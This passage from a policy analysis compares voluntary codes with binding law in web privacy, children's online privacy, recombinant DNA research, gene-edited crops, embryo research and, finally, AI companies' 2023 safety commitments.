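The FTC judged websites by four principles, which went back to a 1973 US government report on computerized records. Notice meant telling people what data a site collected and how it used that data. Choice meant letting people refuse further uses of their data, such as marketing. Access meant letting them see and correct their data, and security meant protecting it from misuse. The principles were older than the web and named no technology, so the framework's warning about outmoded rules hardly applied to them.

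In March 1998, 40 FTC employees spent two weeks searching more than 1,400 websites. The FTC reported that 92 percent of the 674 sites in its general sample collected personal information, but only 14 percent posted anything about what they did with it. About 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy. All five commissioners voted to release the findings. The agency asked Congress for a law to protect children but gave the industry more time to address privacy for adults.

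Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran the next survey in early 1999 with funding from industry. She drew 361 sites from a list of the web's 7,500 busiest servers. Two-thirds now posted some kind of privacy statement, but only 10 percent touched on all four principles. She also studied the 100 busiest sites for the Online Privacy Alliance, an industry group, and found that 22 percent touched on all four. The FTC praised the progress and again decided not to ask for a general law.

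The agency did its own survey in February and March 2000. It covered a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. This time its staff also read the statements to see what they promised.

| Survey | Sites | Any privacy statement | All four principles, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 674 general commercial sites | 14% | – |
| FTC, 1998 | 111 most popular sites | 71% | – |
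| Georgetown, 1999 | 361 busy sites | 66% | 10% |
| Online Privacy Alliance, 1999 | 100 busiest sites | 93% | 22% |
| FTC, 2000 | 335 busy sites, chosen at random | 88% | 20% |
| FTC, 2000 | 91 of the 100 busiest sites | 100% | 42% |

The last column for 2000 covers only sites that collected personally identifying information, as nearly all sites did. The jump from 14 to 66 percent exaggerates the industry's progress, because the FTC took its 1998 sample from a business directory regardless of traffic. The figures for the most popular sites are easier to compare, and they also rose every year.

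The scoring in 2000 was generous. A site could meet the access test by letting people update an email address, and the security test with one sentence about security. The FTC's staff recorded what sites promised but could not check whether the sites kept those promises. The staff also found that 57 percent of the random sites had outside companies, mostly advertising networks, trying to place cookies, small files that can track a person from site to site. Only 22 percent of those sites told visitors about it.

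Enforcement was weaker still. Industry's main enforcement tool was the privacy seal, a badge that a website could display if it followed a set of rules and let the seal's issuer monitor its compliance. Only 8 percent of the random sites and 45 percent of the busiest ones had a seal. Of the 27 random sites with a seal, only about half met all four principles.

In May 2000 the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to recommend a binding law. The majority wanted Congress to require all four principles in broad, technology-neutral terms and let an agency write the details, while seal programs continued. The White House had said in 1997 that it would reconsider if self-regulation failed, and the majority had now concluded that self-regulation was not enough.

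The existing law also discouraged companies from making promises. The FTC could punish a website for breaking its own privacy policy, as it did with GeoCities, a popular site that had misled members about why it was collecting their data. But it generally could not require a site to have a policy. Jerry Berman (2000), who ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told a Senate committee that companies that did the right thing took on a legal risk that others avoided by doing nothing. He thought this was one reason privacy policies were so vague and hard to read.

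### Swindle's dissent

Orson Swindle, one of the two commissioners who voted against the recommendation, wrote a long and angry dissent. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he calls the report "embarrassingly flawed" and accuses the majority of understating the industry's progress. The 2000 survey had applied a stricter test than Culnan's, so comparing its 20 percent with her 10 percent was misleading. On the closest comparison available, Swindle wrote, the share of sites covering all four principles had risen in one year from 10 to 25 percent in the random samples, and from 22 to 57 percent among the busiest sites.

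Swindle also objected that the majority had not weighed the costs of a law against its benefits. He said it had treated seals as the only form of enforcement, although the FTC could sue companies that broke their promises, and had faulted self-regulation for not ensuring that every website copied the leaders, which he thought no voluntary program could do. He wanted people who cared about privacy to use other websites, or "vote with your mouse."

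Swindle was right about the comparison and about the missing costs. If the share had kept rising at the rate he calculated, most busy websites would have covered all four principles within a few years. But even on his figures, three-quarters of the randomly sampled sites failed a very easy test nearly three years after the framework. Choosing websites by their privacy practices also requires knowing what each site does, and most sites with third-party cookies did not mention those cookies.

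Swindle received some support from a survey that the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank, commissioned in late 2001. It found third-party cookies at 48 percent of the busiest sites, down from 78 percent in the FTC's survey. Companies may have cut back in response to public complaints. They may also have had fewer advertising networks to work with, since the dot-com crash had ruined many.

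The surveys show that most websites did not adopt the protections their own industry recommended, which is strong evidence against the substitution premise. None of the surveys measured harm, so it is unclear how much people lost as a result. The majority would have had a stronger case if it had tried to find out.

### The voluntary bodies after 2000

Congress held hearings on several privacy bills but passed none. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request for a general law. According to Rubinstein's *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, Muris doubted that anyone could draft a good one. He pointed to a recent financial privacy law that had produced confusing notices, and preferred to spend the agency's time on specific harms such as identity theft and spam.

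If soft law works without a serious threat of binding law, the industry's voluntary bodies should have carried on much as before once that threat faded. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) examines what happened to them. The report was published by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, and was meant to influence a new debate over self-regulation. But most of its dates and membership numbers come from the voluntary bodies' own websites and from government documents.

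| Body | Founded | Early membership | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | 14 companies that sold information about people | Closed in 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | More than 60 companies and associations | Little activity after 2001; about 30 members listed in 2011 |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 1998 | 244 companies by 2000 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
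| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | 12 advertising companies | Two members by 2002; revived around 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Large companies including IBM, Ford and AT&T | Handed over its work in 2002 |

The Network Advertising Initiative covered the companies whose cookies the FTC had found on so many websites. It let people opt out of targeted advertising by accepting another cookie that recorded their choice. Clearing cookies, which privacy advice often recommended, also deleted the opt-out. The group's principles required audits of its members, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that any took place. The group assigned complaints to TRUSTe, a company that ran a privacy seal and was a member of the group for a year. TRUSTe's public reports on those complaints became shorter and stopped in 2006.

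Gellman and Dixon conclude that companies supported these bodies to keep regulators away and lost interest once the threat of regulation had passed. The dot-com crash could also explain the loss of interest, at least in the Network Advertising Initiative, because several of its founding members merged or went out of business. But the crash does not explain the timing of the group's revival. Companies began joining again when the FTC scheduled a meeting on targeted advertising in 2007, and the group issued new principles the following year.

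Gellman and Dixon are less fair to the Individual Reference Services Group. When it closed, the group said that the 1999 financial privacy law had made its code unnecessary. They call this a deception because, they say, the law did not cover the group's members. But the group had gone to court to block rules issued under that law that restricted how credit bureaus could pass on personal data, and it had lost in April 2001. Binding rules had therefore replaced part of the code, though they did not cover other parts of the business.

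BBBOnLine had the most demanding program of the five, requiring members to accept outside checks of their practices and a formal complaints process. Gellman and Dixon suspect that these requirements discouraged companies from joining. That would be a serious problem for voluntary codes in general, because a strict code would cover few companies, and relaxing it to attract more would leave their customers with little protection.

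The privacy seal program TRUSTe lasted much longer. In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman found that 5.4 percent of the sites it certified were untrustworthy by a security company's ratings, compared with 2.5 percent of the other sites he examined. This may be because dishonest websites have more reason to want a seal. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle an FTC complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised to make.

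### Do Not Track

Engineers also tried to build privacy choices into web browsers. W3C's Platform for Privacy Preferences, which began in 1997, let a website describe its privacy policy in code. The browser compared the code with the user's settings and could block cookies from sites that did not match. Microsoft's Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites that had no such code, which gave websites a reason to post whatever code would prevent the blocking. In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues examined the codes on 33,139 websites and found errors on about a third of the sites. Many of the codes misrepresented what the site did.

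Do Not Track was a simpler proposal, in which the browser would send a short signal with every page request asking the website and its advertisers not to track the user. In December 2010 the FTC's staff supported the idea and wrote that either legislation or "robust, enforceable self-regulation" could put it into practice. The Obama administration and the industry chose self-regulation. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the main advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would honor the signal.

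The promise applied only if users had chosen the setting themselves. Three months later, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would switch it on by default. Advertisers replied that the signal would no longer reflect anyone's choice, and refused to honor it. Their objection was reasonable, but they also had a lot of money at stake. If few people changed their settings, the share of the public that advertisers could track would depend on the default.

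W3C's working group spent years trying to settle this and other disputes. The advertisers' alliance left the group in September 2013, and most websites kept ignoring the signal. Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser in 2019, soon after the group closed, because websites could use it as one more detail to tell users apart and track them.

The name came from the Do Not Call Registry, a binding scheme that Muris had promoted and the FTC opened in 2003. Telemarketers who call a number on the list can be fined for each call. People registered more than 50 million numbers in the first three months, and Rubinstein calls the list "wildly successful." It has done much less to stop fraudsters, who ignore it, but legitimate companies had a strong reason to comply.

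California has treated two similar browser privacy signals differently. A 2013 state law required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track but let them ignore it. Under the state's newer privacy law, companies must treat the other signal, Global Privacy Control, as a legal request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims, including that it had ignored this signal. The two signals work in almost the same way, so the technology can't explain why companies had to honor only one of them. However, the newer signal has a narrower purpose, and a few settlements do not show how many companies obey it.

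### Children's privacy

Congress did pass a binding law to protect children's privacy online. The FTC surveyed 212 children's websites in 1998 and found that 89 percent collected personal information from children, while fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. Four months after the FTC published these figures, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It covers operators of websites aimed at children under 13, and operators of other sites who know they are collecting data from a child under 13. These operators must tell parents what they collect, get a parent's consent in advance, keep the data secure, and let parents see it.

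The FTC's rule took effect in April 2000, and within weeks Swindle cited press reports that small companies had stopped serving children. One lawyer estimated that compliance would cost her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year. Those reports came too early to show the law's lasting effect, but a cost of that size was a real burden for a small website.

When FTC staff checked 144 children's websites in 2001, about 90 percent of those that collected personal data had a privacy policy, up from 24 percent in 1998. The law did not cause all of this rise, since privacy policies had also spread quickly on sites for adults. More importantly, the law gave children's websites legal duties whether or not they had made any promises about privacy, though many sites still failed to meet some of those duties.

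The law also gave companies a reason not to know how old their users were, because a company that did not know it had young children on its site could avoid asking their parents for consent. Large social networks banned children under 13, and many children lied about their age. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, more than half the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped set it up.

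### Keeping the children's rule up to date

The FTC has been able to revise its rule because Congress delegated some of the definitions to it. The Act lists kinds of personal information, such as names and addresses, and lets the agency add other identifiers that can be used to contact a particular person.

| Review | Result |
|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | The FTC kept the rule unchanged |
| 2010–2012 | From July 2013, the rule also covered photographs, voice recordings, location data, and cookies and similar identifiers used to track children across websites |
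| 2019–2025 | From June 2025, it also covered biometric data, such as fingerprints; companies need separate consent before giving children's data to most outside companies, and cannot keep the data indefinitely |

The second review took less than three years and dealt with smartphones and advertising networks that had barely existed in 1998. The third took more than five years, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the resulting changes. That slow pace fits the complaint that agencies have ossified. But the original rule remained in force throughout, so children kept the old protections while they waited for new ones.

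The FTC could not change the limits that Congress wrote into the Act. The age limit is still 13, so the Act does not protect a 14-year-old. A general-audience site is still responsible only if it actually knows that a user is a child.

### Enforcing the children's rule

For many years the FTC enforced the rule lightly. Penalties in its first three cases, in 2001, totaled $100,000, and it brought only about 30 cases in the first two decades. In 2018 Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran automated tests on 5,855 free Android apps for children and found that most were potentially violating the Act, usually because of third-party software the developers had built into the apps. Some developers may not have known what that software was collecting, but the Act still made them responsible for it.

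The penalties then became much larger. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and New York State, which had accused YouTube of using cookies to target advertising at viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent, while telling toy companies how popular the site was with children. Before the 2013 revision, the rule would not have covered most of those cookies. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $275 million for violating the Act.

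The Act also allows for self-regulation. An industry group can run its own compliance program if the FTC approves it, and a company that follows the program counts as complying with the rule. Rubinstein considers this better than a purely voluntary code because members must meet the legal standard and a government agency supervises the program. Gellman and Dixon, who are much more critical of self-regulation, also find fewer signs of failure in this arrangement. They note that few companies have joined, perhaps because joining does not exempt them from any legal duty.

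The FTC's supervision has been patchy. It first removed a program from its approved list in 2021, after its staff had warned that the company running it, Aristotle, might not be monitoring its members properly. The 2025 revision requires the programs to publish lists of their members and give the FTC more information about how they discipline those members.

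## Biotechnology: guidelines that worked and guidelines that did not

Few websites fully adopted the privacy protections their own industry recommended. American biologists had done much better two decades earlier with guidelines on recombinant DNA, the strongest case for the substitution premise. Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, often a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA). A bacterium that takes up the combined molecule copies it every time it divides, and may also make the protein that the added gene encodes.

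### The moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by Fredrickson, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), another biologist telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

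By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to splice DNA, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiments. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The committee also asked NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines.

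Nobody could enforce this moratorium, yet there is no well-documented case of anyone breaking it. It is among the clearest historical examples of successful self-regulation. But it lasted only seven months, covered a small profession in which most leading researchers knew one another, and postponed some experiments rather than permanently banning them.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and that a few experiments should wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

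Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped start the moratorium. Joshua Lederberg, another opponent, had worried about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation." The night before the vote, a panel of lawyers had described how an injured worker might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over the scientists' research. Fredrickson writes that the panel made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. Even at this early stage, the possibility of binding law helped produce the voluntary rules.

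Science for the People, an activist group, argued in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

### The NIH guidelines

The day after the meeting, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to a sealed laboratory with airlocks, and assigned each type of experiment to a level. They banned some experiments, including any that released altered organisms into the environment. Each university doing this research had to set up a committee to check it.

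NIH first substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, after scientists had concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Later revisions exempted most experiments and left more decisions to the universities' own committees. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes the changes to growing experience and to the fact that the expected dangers had not appeared. NIH made these changes without going back to Congress, which is the kind of revision that defenders of soft law have in mind.

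Congress considered a statute anyway. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to make sure everyone, including private companies, followed the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over the next few years. In early 1977 most observers expected one to pass, but none did. Lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules, the evidence on safety became more reassuring, and scientists lobbied hard. Watson, who had come to regret supporting the moratorium, campaigned against any legislation, according to the history *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

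*Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory safety, credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early. That is probably true, but it does not show that the public was better off without a law. Some of the bills would have done little more than extend the NIH guidelines to laboratories that NIH did not fund.

### What gave the guidelines force

A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH money for recombinant DNA research, which gave universities a strong financial reason to watch their own researchers. According to *Pathogen Security*, the guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives federal funds for such research, including privately funded work.

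NIH did penalize people. In 1980 Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene therapy on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He had to resign as head of a division and lost some federal funding. Other breaches had milder consequences. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and started again with an approved plasmid, but the public did not hear about the breach until that autumn. The system had no regular inspections, so it depended heavily on people reporting themselves or their colleagues.

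In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the guidelines became local law. On the day NIH issued them, the city council was holding a heated, televised meeting about a total ban on recombinant DNA research, including at Harvard and MIT. The council instead asked the universities to pause the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, most of them with no scientific training, to study the question. The residents heard months of testimony and recommended letting the work continue under the NIH guidelines with some additional precautions. In February 1977 the council adopted these rules as an ordinance that applied to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research.

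*Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, identifies Ann Arbor, Michigan, as the first city to take up the matter, but finds that the Cambridge debate had a lasting effect because it treated the research as a question of public health in a crowded city. The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Biogen opened a laboratory in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. This is fairly good evidence that a binding rule did not do serious damage, but weak evidence that the ordinance helped, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies under almost any rules.

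### Was this soft law?

The 1974 moratorium was self-regulation, but the NIH guidelines are harder to classify. Under them, NIH could not fine scientists or get court orders, but it could withdraw a laboratory's funding, which most researchers would fear more than a fine. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* calls the guidelines "binding guidance" for research that NIH funded. They worked much like a binding rule for university scientists, and in Cambridge they were one, but they were soft law for companies without federal grants.

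*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) argues from the history of the first guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves effectively. Scientists wrote most of the content, but a government agency issued the guidelines and controlled the grants, so the history is weaker evidence of what a profession can achieve when nobody has that power.

Most large companies said they followed the guidelines, and from 1980 they could submit their projects to NIH for voluntary review. They had reasons to cooperate, since they hired their scientists from universities, feared lawsuits, and needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell drugs such as human insulin, which the agency approved in 1982. But no federal inspector checked their compliance, so it is hard to know how well they followed the guidelines.

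In 1985 Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, injected altered bacteria into trees on its roof without official permission. The Environmental Protection Agency had statutory authority to regulate the bacteria as a pesticide, so it could fine the company and suspend its permit for a field test, while NIH had no power to do either.

It is also hard to say how much harm the guidelines prevented. Fredrickson argues against judging Asilomar by the absence of the feared accidents, because the scientists could not have known in 1975 that none would happen. Their absence does not prove that the guidelines succeeded either, since there would have been few accidents under any rules if the work was never very dangerous. The record is good evidence that researchers complied, but it cannot show that the guidelines would have contained a serious hazard.

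It also does not show that a binding rule would have failed. From 1978, British law required laboratories to notify the authorities of this kind of work, and British scientists remained among the leaders in the field.

### Europe's law on modified organisms

In 1990 the European Community adopted a binding law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and the EU replaced it with a stricter one in 2001. Anyone who wants to grow or sell a GMO must first get authorization, which requires an assessment of the risks to health and the environment, and must then follow labeling and monitoring rules. This law is a leading example of a binding rule that became a problem because of a new technique.

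The 2001 directive exempted "mutagenesis," changing an organism's existing DNA without adding a gene from another species. For decades, plant breeders had done this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful plants. From 2012, a tool called CRISPR made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen point. In 2015 a French farmers' union and eight other groups went to court over herbicide-resistant crops, arguing that the exemption should not cover newer kinds of mutagenesis. The French court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

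The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018) rests on the following steps.

1. The directive defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally. Both old and new forms of mutagenesis fit that definition. The directive also lists mutagenesis among the exempt techniques of "genetic modification," and there would be no need to exempt it if it did not count as modification.
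2. The word "mutagenesis" does not by itself settle which techniques are exempt. Courts read exceptions narrowly, and the directive's preamble says that the exemption is for techniques "conventionally" used, with "a long safety record." Gene editing had neither when legislators wrote those words.
3. The directive aims to prevent harm before it happens. Gene editing might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes, and could produce new varieties much faster than radiation does. Exempting it would defeat that aim.

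The judges therefore held that the GMO rules covered the new techniques. The first step follows directly from the text, but the second is more open to dispute because it uses the preamble to narrow a word that the directive itself does not qualify. Michal Bobek, the court's adviser on the case, had recommended the opposite. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018) summarizes his view that a general category such as "mutagenesis" should include whatever techniques belong to it at the time of the case, if they meet the directive's other condition on the use of recombinant DNA. Legislators could have prevented the dispute by adding a sentence about future techniques.

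The odd result was that a breeder who caused many random mutations by bombarding seeds with radiation needed no GMO authorization, while one who made a single deliberate change did, even if no standard test could tell that change from a natural mutation.

### What the ruling cost

*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) puts the cost of developing a crop under the GMO rules at several tens of millions of euros, which usually only large multinational companies can afford. Approval also takes many years. Meanwhile, about ten gene-edited plant varieties have won approval for sale in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines. They include a Japanese tomato meant to help control blood pressure and a Chinese wheat that resists mildew. A 2021 European Commission study found that most development was taking place outside the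 EU and mentioned reports that the ruling had hurt research.

These losses are real but easy to overstate. Ten varieties in five countries is a small number, so European shoppers have not missed much yet. Reports from plant breeders who wanted the law changed are not the best measure of its effects. The greater loss is probably the crops that small European companies and public institutes never tried to develop, which nobody can count.

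### The 2026 reform

The Commission did not propose a new law until July 2023, five years after the ruling. Parliament and the member states took almost three more years to adopt it, partly because they disagreed over patents and labels. The new regulation took effect on July 16, 2026, but according to the Commission it will not apply until July 17, 2028, ten years after the ruling. Until then, the old GMO rules still cover gene-edited plants.

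EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) describes the reform as a shift toward regulating a plant by its final genetic makeup rather than by the method used to make it. The regulation sorts plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) into two categories.

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | Those with larger or more complex changes, and any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide |
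| Before sale | Officials check that the plant belongs in this category | Full risk assessment and authorization |
| Labels | On seed | Full labeling and tracing |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |

Excluding herbicide tolerance partly addresses the complaint that the French farmers took to court. Member states can still forbid their farmers to grow NGT-2 plants.

The regulation is not fully technology-neutral, because it covers only two families of techniques, targeted mutagenesis and the transfer of genes between plants that could interbreed. A future method could fall outside it. Regnault-Roger and colleagues note that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no regulatory route of their own.

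The Commission must also write the detailed rules for checking NGT-1 plants, and it asked the public for evidence on August 31, 2026. In their *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026), two longtime critics of genetic modification call the criteria "exceptionally loose," partly because a plant can qualify after a deletion of any size. They want developers to sequence each plant's whole genome and measure changes in its proteins and chemistry. Such tests would catch some unintended changes, but requiring them only for edited plants would partly restore the old imbalance between those plants and plants bred by radiation.

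Europe's experience strongly supports the staleness premise, and it shows how much harm a stale rule can do when it requires approval in advance. As with the American email rule, a voluntary code could not have helped.

### Britain's law on human embryos

British law on embryo research has kept up with the science much better. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In 1984, a government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers be required to have a license to work on human embryos and not be allowed to grow them for more than 14 days. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

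While Parliament debated what to do, medical bodies set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985 to approve research and inspect clinics. It was the kind of soft law the substitution premise describes, and it worked reasonably well as a stopgap. Researchers had a strong reason to support the authority, since a bill to ban their work had just won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote.

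The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 replaced this arrangement with a statutory authority and made it a crime to do research on embryos without a license or to keep an embryo beyond 14 days. Parliament has changed the rules several times since.

| Year | New development | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Scientists had learned to grow stem cells from human embryos | Parliament approved regulations that allowed research for more purposes |
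| 2001 | A court held that the Act did not cover cloned embryos | Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks |
| 2008 | Researchers could make embryos in new ways, including from human and animal material | A new act widened the definition of an embryo |
| 2015 | Doctors could use a donor's egg to avoid passing on diseases of the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Parliament approved regulations that allowed it under license |

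In the cloning case, as in the EU ruling, judges relied on a law's purpose to apply an old text to a new technique. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete," but cloning does not involve fertilization. Britain's highest court eventually decided that Parliament had meant to protect every live human embryo created outside the body, however it was made. The decision did little harm because the licensing authority could approve cloning research at a reasonable cost, whereas the EU ruling put gene-edited crops into an approval process that few developers could afford.

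British law has gaps too. Scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, and the Act probably doesn't cover them. British researchers published a voluntary code for this work in 2024. The 14-day limit may also be too strict. The licensing authority has recommended extending it to 28 days, which only Parliament can do.

### Embryo research under guidelines

The United States has no national law setting a 14-day limit. American researchers followed it as a guideline, and in 2016 a team in New York that had kept embryos alive for nearly two weeks stopped the experiment because of it. This is a success for soft law, although the limit had restricted researchers very little before then, because nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive that long. Guidelines were also quicker to change than laws. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped treating longer experiments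 as forbidden and recommended that countries consider them case by case.

American guidelines have been less effective in fertility medicine. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so NIH cannot threaten to withdraw grants from those who do it. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced that a boy had been born after he used a form of the mitochondrial treatment that Britain had just legalized. Zhang had transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico because, he said, there were no rules there. In Britain, a clinic needs the authority's permission to treat each patient, and doctors there had reported eight births by July 2025.

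### The gene-edited children in China

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The aim was to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third edited child was born the following year.

Since 2003, China's health ministry standards had prohibited fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, and its ethical principles for stem cell research had prohibited placing research embryos in a womb. Neither carried serious penalties. An international meeting of scientists had also declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos before the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement.

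These norms restrained nearly everyone, but they did not stop He Jiankui. Many laboratories had the tools to edit an embryo by 2018, and he is the only scientist known to have used them to start a pregnancy. According to Chinese investigators, he raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision, and someone forged the ethics approval. Several American scientists knew about the plan. Some advised against it, but none warned about it publicly, and it was unclear which authority they should have told.

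In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practicing medicine illegally. This was already a crime, so the guidelines were not the only rules that applied. But the crime was acting as a doctor without a license, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict.

China then passed binding laws. Its new civil code, in force since January 2021, requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethics. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

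A ban with a prison sentence would have given the scientist's colleagues a clearer reason to report him and warned the hospital staff who helped, though it might not have deterred someone willing to evade supervision. The delay mattered more here than it did for websites, because the children will carry the edits for life and could pass them on. Even norms that stopped 99 scientists out of 100 would not have protected the children whose embryos the remaining scientist edited.

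### Why the NIH guidelines worked

The NIH guidelines were backed by a funder that most researchers in the field depended on. The American and Chinese guidelines on embryos had no such backing, and private funding makes it less common. Preventive, an American startup that announced plans in 2025 to research embryo editing, raised about $30 million from investors, so it has no public grant that could be withdrawn.

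The guidelines were also specific enough for a local committee to check compliance. A university could see whether an experiment required a sealed laboratory and whether it was taking place in one. Nobody could similarly check whether society had reached "broad agreement" about editing embryos. Companies can keep their experiments secret, but academic scientists wanted to publish their results, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have been evidence against its authors.

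Binding law was a realistic alternative throughout. Congress was considering more than a dozen bills, and Cambridge had shown a city could act within months. Researchers who disliked the guidelines had good reason to think a statute would be worse.

The guidelines were also strictest when there was the least money to be made by breaking them. Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA commercially, was two months old when NIH issued them. By the time it sold shares to the public in October 1980, NIH had already exempted much of the research from the strictest requirements. Most scientists therefore never had to choose for long between following the guidelines and getting rich. If the experiments had turned out to be dangerous, NIH would have had to keep the strict rules in place while the industry grew, and companies without federal grants could have ignored them.

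## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

The NIH guidelines worked largely because NIH paid for the research. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research with revenue and investors' money, so no funder can discipline them in the same way. The companies have nevertheless made public promises about safety since 2023, and researchers have tried to find out how many they kept.

### AI soft law before ChatGPT

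Most of the 634 programs in Marchant and Gutierrez's database, all from 2001 to 2019, had no public mechanism to enforce compliance, though even a committee or an internal procedure counted as one, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Nearly four-fifths of the programs were sets of principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 12 were voluntary bans or moratoria.

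These figures describe what the programs promised on paper and cannot show whether anyone followed them. The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favors light regulation, funded an Arizona State University project on AI soft law, according to Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021). The finding that enforcement is scarce is inconvenient for people who want soft law to replace regulation, so the funding is little reason to doubt it.

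*Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023) recommended a stronger kind of soft law for AI. A shorter article for the OECD's AI policy website, also called *Soft law 2.0*, explains that a program should include incentives and mechanisms from the start. An incentive is a reason to comply, such as access to insurance, grants or leading journals, a better reputation, or the wish to avoid a stricter law. Mechanisms are how an organization carries out its promise and lets others check it, such as a dedicated team, a budget, a supervising committee or an outside verifier. Mechanisms are of limited use without incentives, because a company with no reason to comply can set up a committee and ignore it.

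### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models before release, which means having people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behavior. They also promised to share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and reward people who report flaws. The other four commitments were to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what each model can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

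The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The commitments were therefore meant as a stopgap, the role that the substitution premise gives to soft law. Congress has not since passed a law covering those issues.

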